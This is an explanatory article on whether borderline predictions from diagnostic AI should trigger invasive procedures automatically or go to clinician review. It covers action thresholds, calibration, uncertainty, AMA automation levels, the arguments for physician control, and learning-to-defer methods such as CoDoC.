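# Clinician review or automatic action for borderline predictions in medical AI

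## Borderline predictions and the decision to act on them

Diagnostic algorithms use images, laboratory results or medical records to estimate the probability that a patient has a disease. Hospitals use these estimates to help decide who should have an invasive procedure, such as a biopsy or a catheter study, which enters the body and can injure the patient. The decision is easy when the estimate is very high or very low. A borderline prediction is so close to the point where the procedure becomes worthwhile that a small error in the estimate would change the decision.

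Suppose an algorithm analyses a mammogram showing a small lesion and puts the woman's chance of cancer at 5%. If that figure is right, biopsying twenty women like her would, on average, put nineteen through the procedure for no benefit, while biopsying none would leave one cancer to grow. The hospital's booking system could schedule the biopsy immediately based on the prediction, or it could send the images to a radiologist and wait for a review.

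Radiologists already sort such lesions by their likelihood of malignancy, using the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, describe the two categories on either side of the usual biopsy line. Category 3 covers findings with a likelihood of up to 2%, and the patient generally returns for another scan after a short interval. Category 4A runs from above 2% to 10% and usually leads to biopsy. A lesion at 5% is a 4A, so in most clinics this woman would have a biopsy. *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?* reports that little is known about the best cut-off, and that about three-quarters of the just over 700,000 breast biopsies done each year in the United States have benign results. Wang and colleagues want stricter criteria for biopsy within 4A.

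### From a score to a decision

A typical model outputs a number between 0 and 1. This number leads to a decision only when somebody chooses a cut-off and an action, such as operating only on patients who score at or above it. Two measures of how well the resulting rule sorts people are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Both depend on the cut-off, so "90% sensitivity" means little unless the reader knows which cut-off the developers chose.

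*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this dependence with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant from predictors including ultrasound findings, a blood marker and the patient's age. In the paper's data, 41% of the tumours were malignant.

| Cut-off on predicted risk | Sensitivity | Specificity |
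|---|---|---|
| 6% | 98% | 61% |
| 10% | 97% | 70% |
| 20% | 93% | 80% |
| 31% | 88% | 85% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% |

Among a thousand such patients, 410 would have cancer and 590 would not. Raising the cut-off from 6% to 10% would spare about 53 women with benign tumours an operation and miss about 4 more cancers (the percentages are rounded, so these counts are rough). The choice between these two cut-offs affects only those 57 or so women, whose scores fall between 6% and 10%. The 31% cut-off produces the fewest total errors, but Wynants and colleagues advise against choosing it on that basis, because an error count gives a missed ovarian cancer the same weight as an unnecessary operation.

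Screening programmes also track recall, which means calling a screened person back for further assessment that may lead to a biopsy. (Computer scientists use the same word for sensitivity.) Wang and colleagues give recall rates of 10–12% per screening round in the United States and roughly 3–7% in organised European programmes. They attribute over-detection largely to the thresholds and management rules that programmes adopt.

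A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 5% of the cases given a 5% risk have the disease. Its sensitivity and specificity don't show whether this is true, and a model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had tested on 2 million British patients. Given one random patient who went on to have a cardiovascular event and one who did not, either model would score the first higher 77 or 78% of the time. But the Framingham scores were consistently too high. At the customary cut-off of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206.

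If only 2% of lesions scored at 5% are malignant, the booking system will schedule biopsies for many women who should have had a repeat scan. Checking the model's average prediction is not enough to catch this, because the average can match the overall rate of disease even when scores around 5% are badly off. Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting predicted against observed risk over the whole range, and they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of machine learning in cardiac surgery, calibration is the performance measure that medical machine-learning studies most often omit.

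### The action threshold

The standard way to place the cut-off is to find the probability of disease at which acting and not acting are equally good, and to act only above it. This method comes from the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* traces their single treatment threshold to a 1975 paper, and they developed it further in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980).

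Let p be the probability of disease. Let U be the loss from a needless procedure, that is, the pain, bleeding, infection and worry it causes in a patient who turns out not to have the disease. Let M be the loss from a missed disease: how much worse off a patient with the disease is without the procedure than with it. A clinic that goes ahead incurs U whenever the patient is healthy, so its expected loss is (1 − p)U. A clinic that holds back incurs M whenever the patient is ill, so its expected loss is pM. Going ahead is better when

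pM > (1 − p)U.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(U + M) > U, and therefore

p > U / (U + M).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of disease above which the expected benefit of a procedure exceeds its expected harm. Only the ratio of U to M matters, so they can be measured in any shared unit. If a needless biopsy counts as 1 and a missed cancer as 19, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. The woman whose lesion has a 5% probability of cancer is exactly at that threshold.

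Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, express the same result using four outcomes, for patients with or without the disease, treated or untreated. The benefit B is how much better patients with the disease do if treated. The harm H is how much worse patients without it do if treated. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H), which is the same as U/(U + M) with U = H and M = B.

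M is the difference between the risk of harm when the disease is missed and the risk when it is detected, not the severity of the disease alone. For ovarian tumours, Wynants and colleagues put the risk of death or severe illness at 95% after a missed cancer and 15% after a detected one, and the risk of serious complications from removing a benign tumour at 5%. M is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. Using 95 as M would give a threshold of 5%, which is a small error because treatment helps a great deal on these figures. When treatment achieves almost nothing, even for a severe disease, M approaches zero and the threshold approaches 100%.

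A riskier procedure raises the threshold. If the lesion lies deep in the lung and a needless biopsy counts as 4, with M still at 19, the threshold becomes 4/23, or about 17%. A slower disease also raises it, because waiting for the next scan does less damage. With U at 1 and M down to 4, the threshold is 20%, and with both changes together it is 50%. Prostate biopsy is a real example of high thresholds. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* evaluates a risk model at thresholds of 20%, 25% and 30%, which correspond to an M between four times and a little over twice U, and suggests higher thresholds for men who have other serious illnesses or a short life expectancy. The BI-RADS line at 2%, if read as an action threshold, implies that a missed breast cancer is as bad as 49 needless biopsies. A prediction is borderline only in relation to a threshold, so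 a 5% prediction can be borderline for one procedure and patient, and well above or far below the threshold for another.

The method requires values for U and M, and people disagree about what those should be. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to find the probability of tuberculosis above which doctors should start treatment. Calculations from the known harms of the disease and the drugs give 2–3%, but clinicians give answers between 20% and 50% when asked directly. In a Rwandan study with 28 participants, the calculated threshold was 2.8%, rising to 11.9% once the researchers included cost and regret, while the participants' intuitive threshold was 52.5%. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that clinicians weigh a death caused by their treatment more heavily than a death from the untreated disease. Whether that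 is a bias or a moral position, software that used the calculated threshold would start treatment for many patients whom doctors would not treat. The resulting dispute would appear to be about the algorithm's accuracy when it was actually about U and M.

The right threshold depends on the action it triggers. Wynants and colleagues point out that surgery calls for a higher threshold than referral for magnetic resonance imaging, and that where waiting lists are long, the harm assigned to a needless referral should include the delay it causes other patients. A threshold chosen for one purpose can do serious harm when used for another. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts in-hospital death among neurocritical-care patients. At the model's chosen threshold, nearly 70% of patients in the high-risk group survived to discharge,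 and the paper warns against using that threshold to trigger limits on treatment.

### A further test in the middle range

For a breast lesion that has a 5% chance of being cancer, a clinic usually has options besides biopsy and doing nothing. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* splits the single threshold in two. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold and treat without more tests above a "test-treatment" threshold. Between the two, the doctor should test and follow the result. Pauker and Kassirer's final step was treatment, but for the breast lesion, biopsy takes the place of treatment and a safer examination, such as ultrasound, takes the place of the test.

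de Rooij and colleagues give formulas for both thresholds. For a further test with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and in the notation used above, they are:

testing threshold = (1 − Sp)U / [(1 − Sp)U + Se·M]

test-treatment threshold = Sp·U / [Sp·U + (1 − Se)M]

Suppose the extra scan has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. With U = 1 and M = 19, the thresholds are about 1.2% and 30%, so the 5% lesion is well inside the range for testing. A positive scan would raise the probability of cancer to about 19%, and a negative one would lower it to about 0.7%, both well away from the 5% line.

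Among a thousand women with a 5% risk, biopsying everyone means 950 needless biopsies, for a loss of 950 if each counts as 1. Biopsying no one misses 50 cancers at 19 apiece, which is also a loss of 950. Scanning everyone first and biopsying only those with a positive result leads to 190 needless biopsies and 5 missed cancers, a loss of 285. The scan is therefore worthwhile as long as its own harm per woman is less than about two-thirds of the harm of a needless biopsy. De Rooij and colleagues caution that a test with costs or risks of its own may not be worth doing even between the two thresholds, particularly for patients who only just exceed the lower one.

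Because the losses tie at 950, it makes no difference on average, according to the model's own numbers, whether the clinic acts or waits at the threshold. New information is worth more there than at any other probability. A radiologist who looks at the same image and knows nothing the algorithm lacked can only choose between two equal losses, but one who pulls up the previous mammogram, examines the breast or orders an ultrasound adds new information, as the further test would.

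Moving the cut-off alone trades one kind of error for the other. *Combined morphology and distribution features for risk stratification* finds that, among patients who had biopsies for breast microcalcifications, starting biopsies at category 4B instead of 4A would raise specificity from 48.0% to 81.1% but lower sensitivity from 96.3% to 89.0%. Adding a test can do better. *Impact of contrast-enhanced ultrasound optimized breast imaging reporting and data system category* reports on 148 lesions in category 4A or above on ordinary ultrasound, 77 of them malignant. Raising the cut-off to 4B on the same images would have reduced the biopsies to 68 but missed 36 cancers. Keeping the cut-off at 4A and adding contrast-enhanced ultrasound, which shows blood flow in the lesion, would have meant 111 biopsies and 3 missed cancers. More than half of these lesions were malignant, so the gain will not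 be the same size in women with a 5% risk, but the comparison between the two strategies is still useful.

### Two meanings of "uncertain"

Doctors and engineers both call the 5% lesion uncertain, often for different reasons. If the algorithm's developers had data on thousands of similar lesions, and one in twenty was malignant, the 5% is well founded. More data of the same kind would not change the figure, but nobody knows whether this woman has cancer. Statisticians call this uncertainty about the outcome aleatoric. If the developers had only a dozen similar lesions, because the woman has an unusual combination of features, the 5% could as easily have been 1% or 15%. This uncertainty about the probability itself is called epistemic.

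*Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* describes a model with two kinds of uncertainty, one from mixed outcomes among similar patients and one from limited data. Patients with middling levels of the antibody IgE and a normal count of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) get a 0.443 probability of being allergic. This near-even estimate is sound because some people with those markers are allergic and others are not. The estimate for patients with low IgE and a markedly raised eosinophil count is based on only 36 participants, so its margin of error is much wider.

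Uncertainty in a risk estimate can be enough to change a borderline decision. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were 5% or more. The fitted equation puts his risk at 5.1%, so he would choose the biopsy. They then refitted the model on many resampled versions of the data, which gave a distribution of plausible risks for him. The mean of that distribution is 4.7%, which is below his threshold. Riley and colleagues expect such reversals mainly when the estimate is near the threshold and the distribution is skewed.

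The man's decision changed because the mean shifted. If the distribution had been just as wide but with a mean of 5.1%, biopsy would still have been the best choice that day. A wide spread instead affects how useful it would be to find out more. Riley and colleagues propose calculating how much of the distribution falls on each side of the threshold, and they suggest that a split of, say, 60% to 40% might justify gathering more information before acting. They also note that estimates are less certain for people who were poorly represented in the development data, so this kind of uncertainty burdens some people more than others.

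A booking system that receives only the figure 5% will treat a well-founded estimate and a poorly founded one the same way. To treat them differently, it needs a second number that measures how well-founded the estimate is, and producing a trustworthy one is a separate technical problem.

### Degrees of automation

Several arrangements lie between a radiologist who decides everything and a machine that performs the biopsy. Most of them fit, approximately, into a classification from the American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the codes American doctors use to report and bill their services. Frank, Jarrin and colleagues (2022) explain the classification's origin in *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines*. An AMA working group noticed that many devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration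 still had no CPT code, and concluded that applications for new codes needed standard terms for what software does in relation to the physician's work. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which the editorial panel revised in May 2026, classifies software as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, and divides autonomous software into three levels.

| Arrangement | What the software does | What the clinician does | Appendix S |
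|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging | Marks the case or reports a risk score | Decides and orders | Assistive or augmentative |
| Drafting | Prepares a biopsy order | Signs or rejects it | Autonomous, Level I |
| Booking unless a clinician objects | Sends an alert, then books | Can cancel before the booking takes effect | Autonomous, Level II |
| Booking outright | Books at once | Oversees, and steps in on own initiative | Autonomous, Level III |
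| Performing | Carries out the biopsy by robot | Supervises | No separate level |

Automatic action means a step in care that an algorithm's output triggers before any clinician has reviewed the case. This includes booking a patient outright. It also includes booking a patient unless a clinician objects, if the time for objections runs out and nobody has looked at the case. Clinician review means that a qualified person examines the case and can change the decision before it takes effect, so an audit a month later does not count.

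CPT codes already cover some software that acts without a physician. Frank and colleagues cite a retinal exam for diabetic eye disease that requires no physician to interpret the images. According to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the panel has accepted 43 codes under its AI taxonomy, in fields from cardiology to insulin dosing. But *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes current deployments as still substantially under human supervision. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* warns against assigning a single level of autonomy to a robot that would carry out procedures, because the robot may move a needle unaided while a person still approves every use of it.

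A mistaken automatic all-clear is harder to catch than a mistaken automatic biopsy booking. After a booking, someone has to contact the patient, who can decline, and the radiologist who is to take the sample normally images the lesion again and can cancel the procedure. When a case is closed as normal, there is often no such later check. The woman receives a letter with a clear result, and nobody has a reason to reopen her images until her next breast screening, which comes after two years under the main American recommendation and after three in Britain. If she did have cancer, the first sign of the mistake may be an interval cancer, which is one diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one.

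There are three main views on who should settle borderline predictions. The first is that a clinician should decide every invasive step. The AMA reported that Richard Frank, who co-chaired the working group behind the CPT classification, told an audience that autonomous devices are "still going to be under the judgment of the prudent physician". The second is that software should handle the clear cases and refer those in a deferral band around the threshold to a clinician. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* takes a similar position, favouring the automation of routine work while showing clinicians the limits of a model's knowledge in each case. The third and most permissive view is that software should also act on borderline predictions without review, wherever patients do at least as well under its decisions as under those of the clinicians who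 would otherwise decide.

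## The case for a clinician deciding every invasive step

The AMA's policy is close to the first view but allows exceptions. Tyroch (2026) reprints the current text in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, a resolution put to the association's private-practice section. The policy requires any clinical decision that AI influences to include set points at which a qualified human can intervene. That person is a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI and who, "with few exceptions", can override the output. The more harm a patient could suffer, the earlier in the care plan the physician's judgement should come. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates went further and told the association to press for laws requiring that autonomous and semi-autonomous tools, including diagnostic ones, operate at the direction of the treating physician, as Henry (2026) reports in *With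 AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, takes a similar position. Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita report in *Annals On Call* (2024) that the college's 2024 policy is for AI to "complement and not supplant" clinicians' reasoning. The ACP published a second paper in September 2026, and according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026), it now wants autonomous AI to be rare and limited to low-risk, low-complexity decisions, with a clinician always available. A biopsy on a borderline prediction is hard to describe as low-risk or low-complexity.

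*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, argues for "AI teammates, not AI doctors". It relies heavily on a Stanford experiment in which a diagnostic system built from the best AI agent for each subtask reached 67.7% accuracy, while a system of weaker but better-integrated agents reached 77.4%. Since both systems were software, the result supports testing whole systems more than it supports adding a doctor. The commentary's better argument is about what people contribute, such as judgement in unprecedented cases and accountability for the result. It accepts autonomy for high-volume, low-risk work like reporting normal chest X-rays, but rejects it for high-stakes diagnosis and treatment.

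The AMA may eventually change its position. In October 2026 it released a framework for AI agents that perform clinical functions. Kallur quotes the framework's central principle in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*: "clinical authority should be earned through evidence". Under that principle, physician control is a strong default that good enough evidence could displace.

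A radiologist could review the case of the woman with the 5% lesion before the booking system sends her an appointment, or after the booking but before the needle goes in. Supporters of clinician control have four main arguments, not all of which require the earlier review.

### Information the model lacks

A model that reads mammograms may receive only the images and the patient's age. A clinician can find out that she has felt a lump, that the lesion looked the same four years ago, that she has severe heart failure, or that she would much rather have another scan than a biopsy. Centor and colleagues warn that incomplete or flawed inputs lead to flawed outputs, which can mislead the physician.

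Near the action threshold, one such fact can reverse the decision. Suppose the probability of cancer is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. If benign lesions are four times as likely as cancers to stay unchanged for four years, a scan from four years ago showing the same lesion would cut the odds to 1 to 76, or about 1.3%, which favours waiting. If instead the woman has a lump that is three times as common with cancer as without it, the odds rise to 3 to 19, or about 14%, which favours biopsy. Both ratios are invented for illustration.

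Her heart failure may leave the probability of cancer at 5%, but if she is likely to die of heart disease first, finding the cancer does her less good. If M, the loss from a missed cancer, falls from 19 to 9 while a needless biopsy still counts as 1, the action threshold rises from 5% to 10%, and she is better off without the biopsy. Her wishes also affect the threshold because they determine how much each outcome matters to her.

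Developers can close part of this gap by giving the model earlier images and the medical record. Patients' preferences are harder to supply. A questionnaire could collect some, but many patients have no settled view about a biopsy until someone describes the options. The ACP says in its 2026 paper that AI cannot appreciate a patient's values over time, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).

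The argument fails if the reviewer sees only the image and the score. Such a reviewer might still notice that the software had mistaken a skin fold for a lesion, but that would depend on skill in reading images. Whether a second reading of the same image improves decisions is an empirical question.

If the concern is that the software may be missing information, a clinician doesn't have to review every case before a biopsy is booked. A radiologist who opens the full record on the morning of the biopsy can still cancel it, although the woman will have spent the days before it worrying. A case that the software closes as normal gets no later check, so an automatic all-clear needs earlier review than an automatic booking does.

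### Harm that cannot be undone

Unlike a booking, which a hospital can cancel, a biopsy cannot be undone. How much this matters depends on the procedure. Bruening and colleagues (2010), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Core-Needle and Open Surgical Biopsy to Diagnose Breast Lesions*, found severe complications in fewer than 1% of core-needle breast biopsies, which take samples through a hollow needle, compared with 2–10% of open surgical biopsies.

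Lung biopsy is riskier. Wiener and colleagues (2011), in *Population-Based Risk for Complications After Transthoracic Needle Lung Biopsy of a Pulmonary Nodule*, analysed the records of 15,865 adults in four American states. Air leaked into the chest and partly or fully collapsed the lung in 15% of biopsies. A chest drain was needed in 6.6% of all biopsies, and 1% caused significant bleeding. At those rates, a thousand needless biopsies would mean about 150 collapsed lungs, 66 of them needing a drain. Both studies are more than a decade old, so a hospital setting a threshold today should use its own recent figures.

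The problem with this argument is that a missed cancer can also do permanent harm, if the tumour spreads while the clinic waits. The threshold formula already counts permanent harm from both acting and waiting, but it doesn't determine whether a person or a program should apply the threshold.

An invasive step can't be undone, which is a reason to pause before taking it. Waiting a day for a review rarely changes the outlook for a small breast lesion, and it leaves open the choice of whether to proceed. But the pause is valuable only if it might bring new information, so a reviewer limited to the image and the score gains little from it. The case for clinician control here therefore depends on the earlier argument about missing information.

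A clinician usually needs to review the decision only before the procedure itself, since a booking can be cancelled. Lung biopsy is a partial exception. Patients who take blood thinners may have to stop them several days beforehand, which raises their risk of a clot, so an unreviewed booking can cause harm before the patient reaches the hospital. Earlier review in these cases fits the AMA's rule that the physician should be involved sooner when the potential harm is greater.

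### Consent

A patient has to agree to a biopsy, and her agreement means little unless somebody has explained why it is proposed and what the alternatives are. For the 5% lesion, that means telling her that about one woman in twenty with such a lesion has cancer, what the biopsy involves, and that she could have an ultrasound first or return for another scan in six months.

Physicians doubt that they can always give such explanations when AI is involved. In *Exploring Physicians' Willingness to Integrate Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 297 physicians in Jordan, 63.3% agreed that valid consent would be difficult to obtain because doctors may be unable to explain the AI properly. Centor and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 95.7% of 926 respondents considered it important to be told when an AI program had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment. According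 to epocrates, the ACP says physicians should be ready to explain what a system does and whether it applies to the particular patient, as they already do with clinical trial findings.

This is a sensible standard, and it doesn't require an account of the model's inner workings. Few radiologists could say exactly why a shadow looks suspicious to them. Telling a patient that one in twenty women with her score had cancer may be a better explanation than telling her that a shadow looks suspicious, provided that the model is well calibrated for women like her.

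The need for consent is a strong argument for a conversation before the procedure, but a weaker one for clinician review before the booking, because the person who explains the biopsy needn't be the person who first proposed it. Still, a letter giving the date and time of a biopsy makes the decision look settled. A woman who receives one may never learn that waiting was a reasonable option, and by the time she meets a doctor, she may feel that asking would cause trouble. A hospital could reduce this problem by having the system book a consultation and hold a biopsy slot in reserve.

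A reviewer who sees only the image and the score contributes little to the consent process, because she never meets the patient and cannot tell which alternatives would suit that patient. Consent also offers no protection to women whose cases the software closes, because nobody asks a patient's permission not to biopsy her. The AMA policy helps these women a little by calling for disclosure when AI affects decisions about a patient's care, and for giving patients the chance to request further review by a licensed clinician.

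### Someone to answer for the decision

If a needless lung biopsy leaves a man with a chest drain, he may want to know who decided on the biopsy. Supporters of clinician control think a person should be able to explain the decision to him and face criticism if the explanation is poor. *Where Evidence-Based Medicine Meets AI* argues that AI tools cannot be legally accountable because they have no moral agency. One expert interviewed in *Role-Differentiated AI Competencies and Curriculum Implications for Health Professions Education* treats responsibility for any mistake or harm as part of holding a medical licence.

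Software cannot answer for a decision, so a person should. But that person could answer for the rule instead of for each case. A hospital's head of radiology might choose the model, set the threshold for biopsy at 5%, decide which patients it covers and check the results every month. She could then explain to a patient why people with his score have biopsies, and she could lose her job if she had set the rule carelessly. But she couldn't tell him that anyone had considered his particular case. Some patients will care about that a great deal, and measuring the model's accuracy can't settle whether they are right to.

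The AMA's own policy holds that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for a misdiagnosis and must accept it, so the treating physician does not bear all the responsibility. Courts might decide differently. The AMA's October framework, as Kallur describes it, assigns accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. A radiologist who has a minute with an image and a score has little of any of these, so holding her accountable would tell the patient who is responsible but would not give him a real explanation.

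A clinician who is answerable for a biopsy needs to examine the case before the biopsy begins. Answerability can require her to review the case before the biopsy is booked, but only if she is answerable for the booking.

### When the signature becomes a formality

Critics of mandatory review object that the signature can become a formality. A radiologist with sixty draft biopsy orders to clear in an hour has a minute for each. Most of the drafts look reasonable, and signing is quicker than refusing because a refusal requires a written reason and perhaps a call to a colleague. After some months she may be approving nearly everything. Patients then wait longer and are wrongly assured that a doctor considered their cases, and the hospital's records make the radiologist look responsible for the decisions.

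This drift is hard to notice in borderline cases. Nearly all the women sent for biopsy at a 5% risk of cancer will turn out not to have it, whether the radiologist studied their records or signed without reading them. She can therefore learn almost nothing from the results about how well she is reviewing.

The medical associations know that clinicians can rely too much on automated systems. Centor and colleagues report that experts do this as readily as beginners, and that training has little effect on it. Some critics go further and argue that adding a physician can make good software's decisions worse. *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) contrasts this claim with the official positions of the AMA and the ACP.

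Supporters reply that a signature under such conditions isn't the review they are asking for. Philip Bernard, who chairs the Texas Medical Association's committee on health technology, wants a physician who is "actively engaged" in every clinical decision, as quoted in the association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. To be actively engaged in a borderline biopsy decision, a physician would need enough time, access to the full record and the authority to refuse.

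The ACP and AMA have asked for parts of this. According to epocrates, the ACP's 2026 paper warns that time saved by AI should go to existing patients rather than to seeing more patients. On authority, NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA adopted a policy in November 2026 to seek legal protection for physicians who decline to follow an AI recommendation. The AMA's definition of a qualified human also requires the physician to be able to do the work without the software. A radiologist who has lost that skill through disuse may miss an error even with plenty of time.

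The reply is persuasive as a description of good review, and a hospital can check whether its own review fits by logging how long reviewers spend on each case, whether they open the earlier images and how often they refuse. The refusal rate is especially informative for borderline predictions, because a small piece of new information can change the decision. If reviewers approve 998 of every 1,000 borderline bookings, either the records contain almost nothing useful or reviewers aren't reading them.

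But this kind of review is slow. Finding an old mammogram, checking a medication list and phoning the patient might take fifteen minutes, while a signature takes fifteen seconds. A hospital that cannot spend that long on every case has to decide which patients will get a full review.

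## The case for automating clear cases and deferring uncertain ones

One approach is to use clinicians' time where review is most likely to change the patient's care. The software closes cases with a very low probability of disease, books procedures for cases with a very high probability, and defers the rest to a clinician. Supporters of this approach can accept most of the arguments for clinician control, but they object to spreading it evenly across cases, because fifteen minutes spent on a lesion with a 0.1% chance of cancer are unavailable to a woman whose lesion has a 5% chance.

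### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea predates medical AI. In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed pattern-recognition systems that could decline to answer, an ability engineers call the reject option. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a rejection, the system should answer when its chance of being wrong is below 10% and reject the case otherwise. Computer scientists now use the term selective prediction for withholding the predictions most likely to be wrong.

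Chow's rule assigns the same fixed penalty to every rejected case, whoever takes it over. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* that selective prediction ignores how accurate the human expert is. This is a serious gap in medicine because if the radiologist who takes over gets the hard cases wrong as often as the software does, rejecting them uses up her time without improving accuracy.

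Learning to defer trains a system to choose, case by case, between its own decision and a clinician's. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) traces the method from Chow through papers from 2018 and 2020. It gives the general rule of sending each case to the decision-maker with the lowest expected loss, after adding a penalty for consulting them. The paper's experiments use no medical data, but the rule applies directly to biopsies.

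Some systems train the diagnostic model and the deferral rule together, while others leave the diagnostic model unchanged and train only the part that routes cases. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) note in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* that medical models can be large or proprietary, so changing them may be expensive or forbidden. A hospital that has bought its software will usually have to train only the routing part.

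### Calculating a deferral band

For an invasive procedure there are three options: go ahead, hold back or defer. As before, p is the probability of disease, U the loss from a needless procedure and M the loss from a missed disease. Let r be the cost of a review, which covers the clinician's time and the patient's wait, in the same unit. The reviewer has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, so she sends a share Se of the patients with the disease to the procedure and spares a share Sp of those without it. The expected losses are:

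going ahead: (1 − p)U

holding back: pM

deferring: p(1 − Se)M + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)U + r

The system should defer when the loss from deferring is below both of the others. Deferring beats holding back when

p(1 − Se)M + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)U + r < pM.

Collecting the terms in p gives the bottom of the band:

p > [(1 − Sp)U + r] / [(1 − Sp)U + Se·M].

Deferring beats going ahead when

p(1 − Se)M + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)U + r < (1 − p)U,

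which gives the top:

p < [Sp·U − r] / [Sp·U + (1 − Se)M].

When r is zero, these are the two thresholds that de Rooij and colleagues give for a further test. The calculation treats clinician review as another diagnostic test that has a cost.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a needless biopsy counts as a loss of 1, a missed cancer as 19 and a review as 0.1. If the reviewer has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%, the band runs from (0.2 + 0.1)/(0.2 + 16.15), or about 1.8%, to (0.8 − 0.1)/(0.8 + 2.85), or about 19.2%. For a weaker reviewer, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, it runs from 0.4/11.7, or about 3.4%, to 0.6/8.3, or about 7.2%.

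| Probability of cancer | Biopsy | No biopsy | Defer to stronger reviewer | Defer to weaker reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 3% | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 1.90 | 0.57 | 1.13 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 4.75 | 0.96 | 2.23 |

Either reviewer should see the woman whose lesion has a 5% chance of being malignant. At 3% or 10%, only the stronger reviewer is worth consulting. Deferring to the stronger reviewer is worthwhile throughout BI-RADS category 4A (2–10%), while deferring to the weaker one is worthwhile in only about half of that range. A hospital whose radiologists have a minute per case should therefore defer fewer cases than one whose radiologists have time to review each case properly.

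The same formulas show what goes wrong when nobody asks how good the reviewer is. If she never made a mistake, the band would run from 0.5% to 90%, and a hospital that assumed this would send her almost everyone except the women at very low risk. At the other extreme, the band disappears. It exists only if

(Se + Sp − 1) · UM/(U + M) > r.

With these figures, UM/(U + M) is 0.95, so at the threshold the stronger reviewer is worth consulting if a review costs less than about 0.62, and the weaker one if it costs less than about 0.29. A reviewer who decides by coin toss has Se + Sp = 1, so consulting them has no benefit even if the review is free.

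The quality of the review also depends on the information the reviewer has. Montreuil and colleagues extend the deferral rule so that the system chooses both the expert and the information to obtain for that expert. Suppose the weaker reviewer sees only the image and the score, and that fetching the old mammogram and the medical record would make her as accurate as the stronger one. At 5%, her expected loss would drop from 0.77 to 0.43, so fetching them is worthwhile if the burden of doing so is less than about a third of that of a needless biopsy.

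The calculation assumes that the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity are the same at every probability in the band, which may well be false. Lesions that the software scores near 5% may also be the ones that look ambiguous to a person. Suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80% over the whole band, but only 50% and 60% for lesions close to 5%. The expected loss from deferring one of those lesions would be 0.475 for missed cancers, 0.38 for needless biopsies and 0.1 for the review. The total of 0.955 is slightly worse than the 0.95 from either biopsying or waiting. Deferral would then be slightly worse than automatic action in the middle of the band, where the software is least decisive. To find out whether this happens, a hospital needs records of how its own clinicians did at each score.

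### Learning the band from past cases

In 2023, researchers from Google and their collaborators published CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system that works from such records. For each past case, it needs the diagnostic model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true answer from a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). It doesn't need the images or access to the diagnostic model's inner workings.

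The diagnostic model calls a case positive when its score is above a fixed cut-off. Above the cut-off, a clinician can help by clearing healthy people or do harm by dismissing real disease. Below it, she can help by catching disease or do harm by raising false alarms. CoDoC uses the past cases to estimate how often each of these happens at every score. The hospital sets how much sensitivity counts relative to specificity, which plays a similar role to U and M in the calculation above. CoDoC combines the estimates and this weighting into what Dvijotham and colleagues call an advantage function. It defers to the clinician at scores where the function favours her and uses the model's answer elsewhere. Because each score has its own estimate, the method allows clinicians' accuracy to vary with the score.

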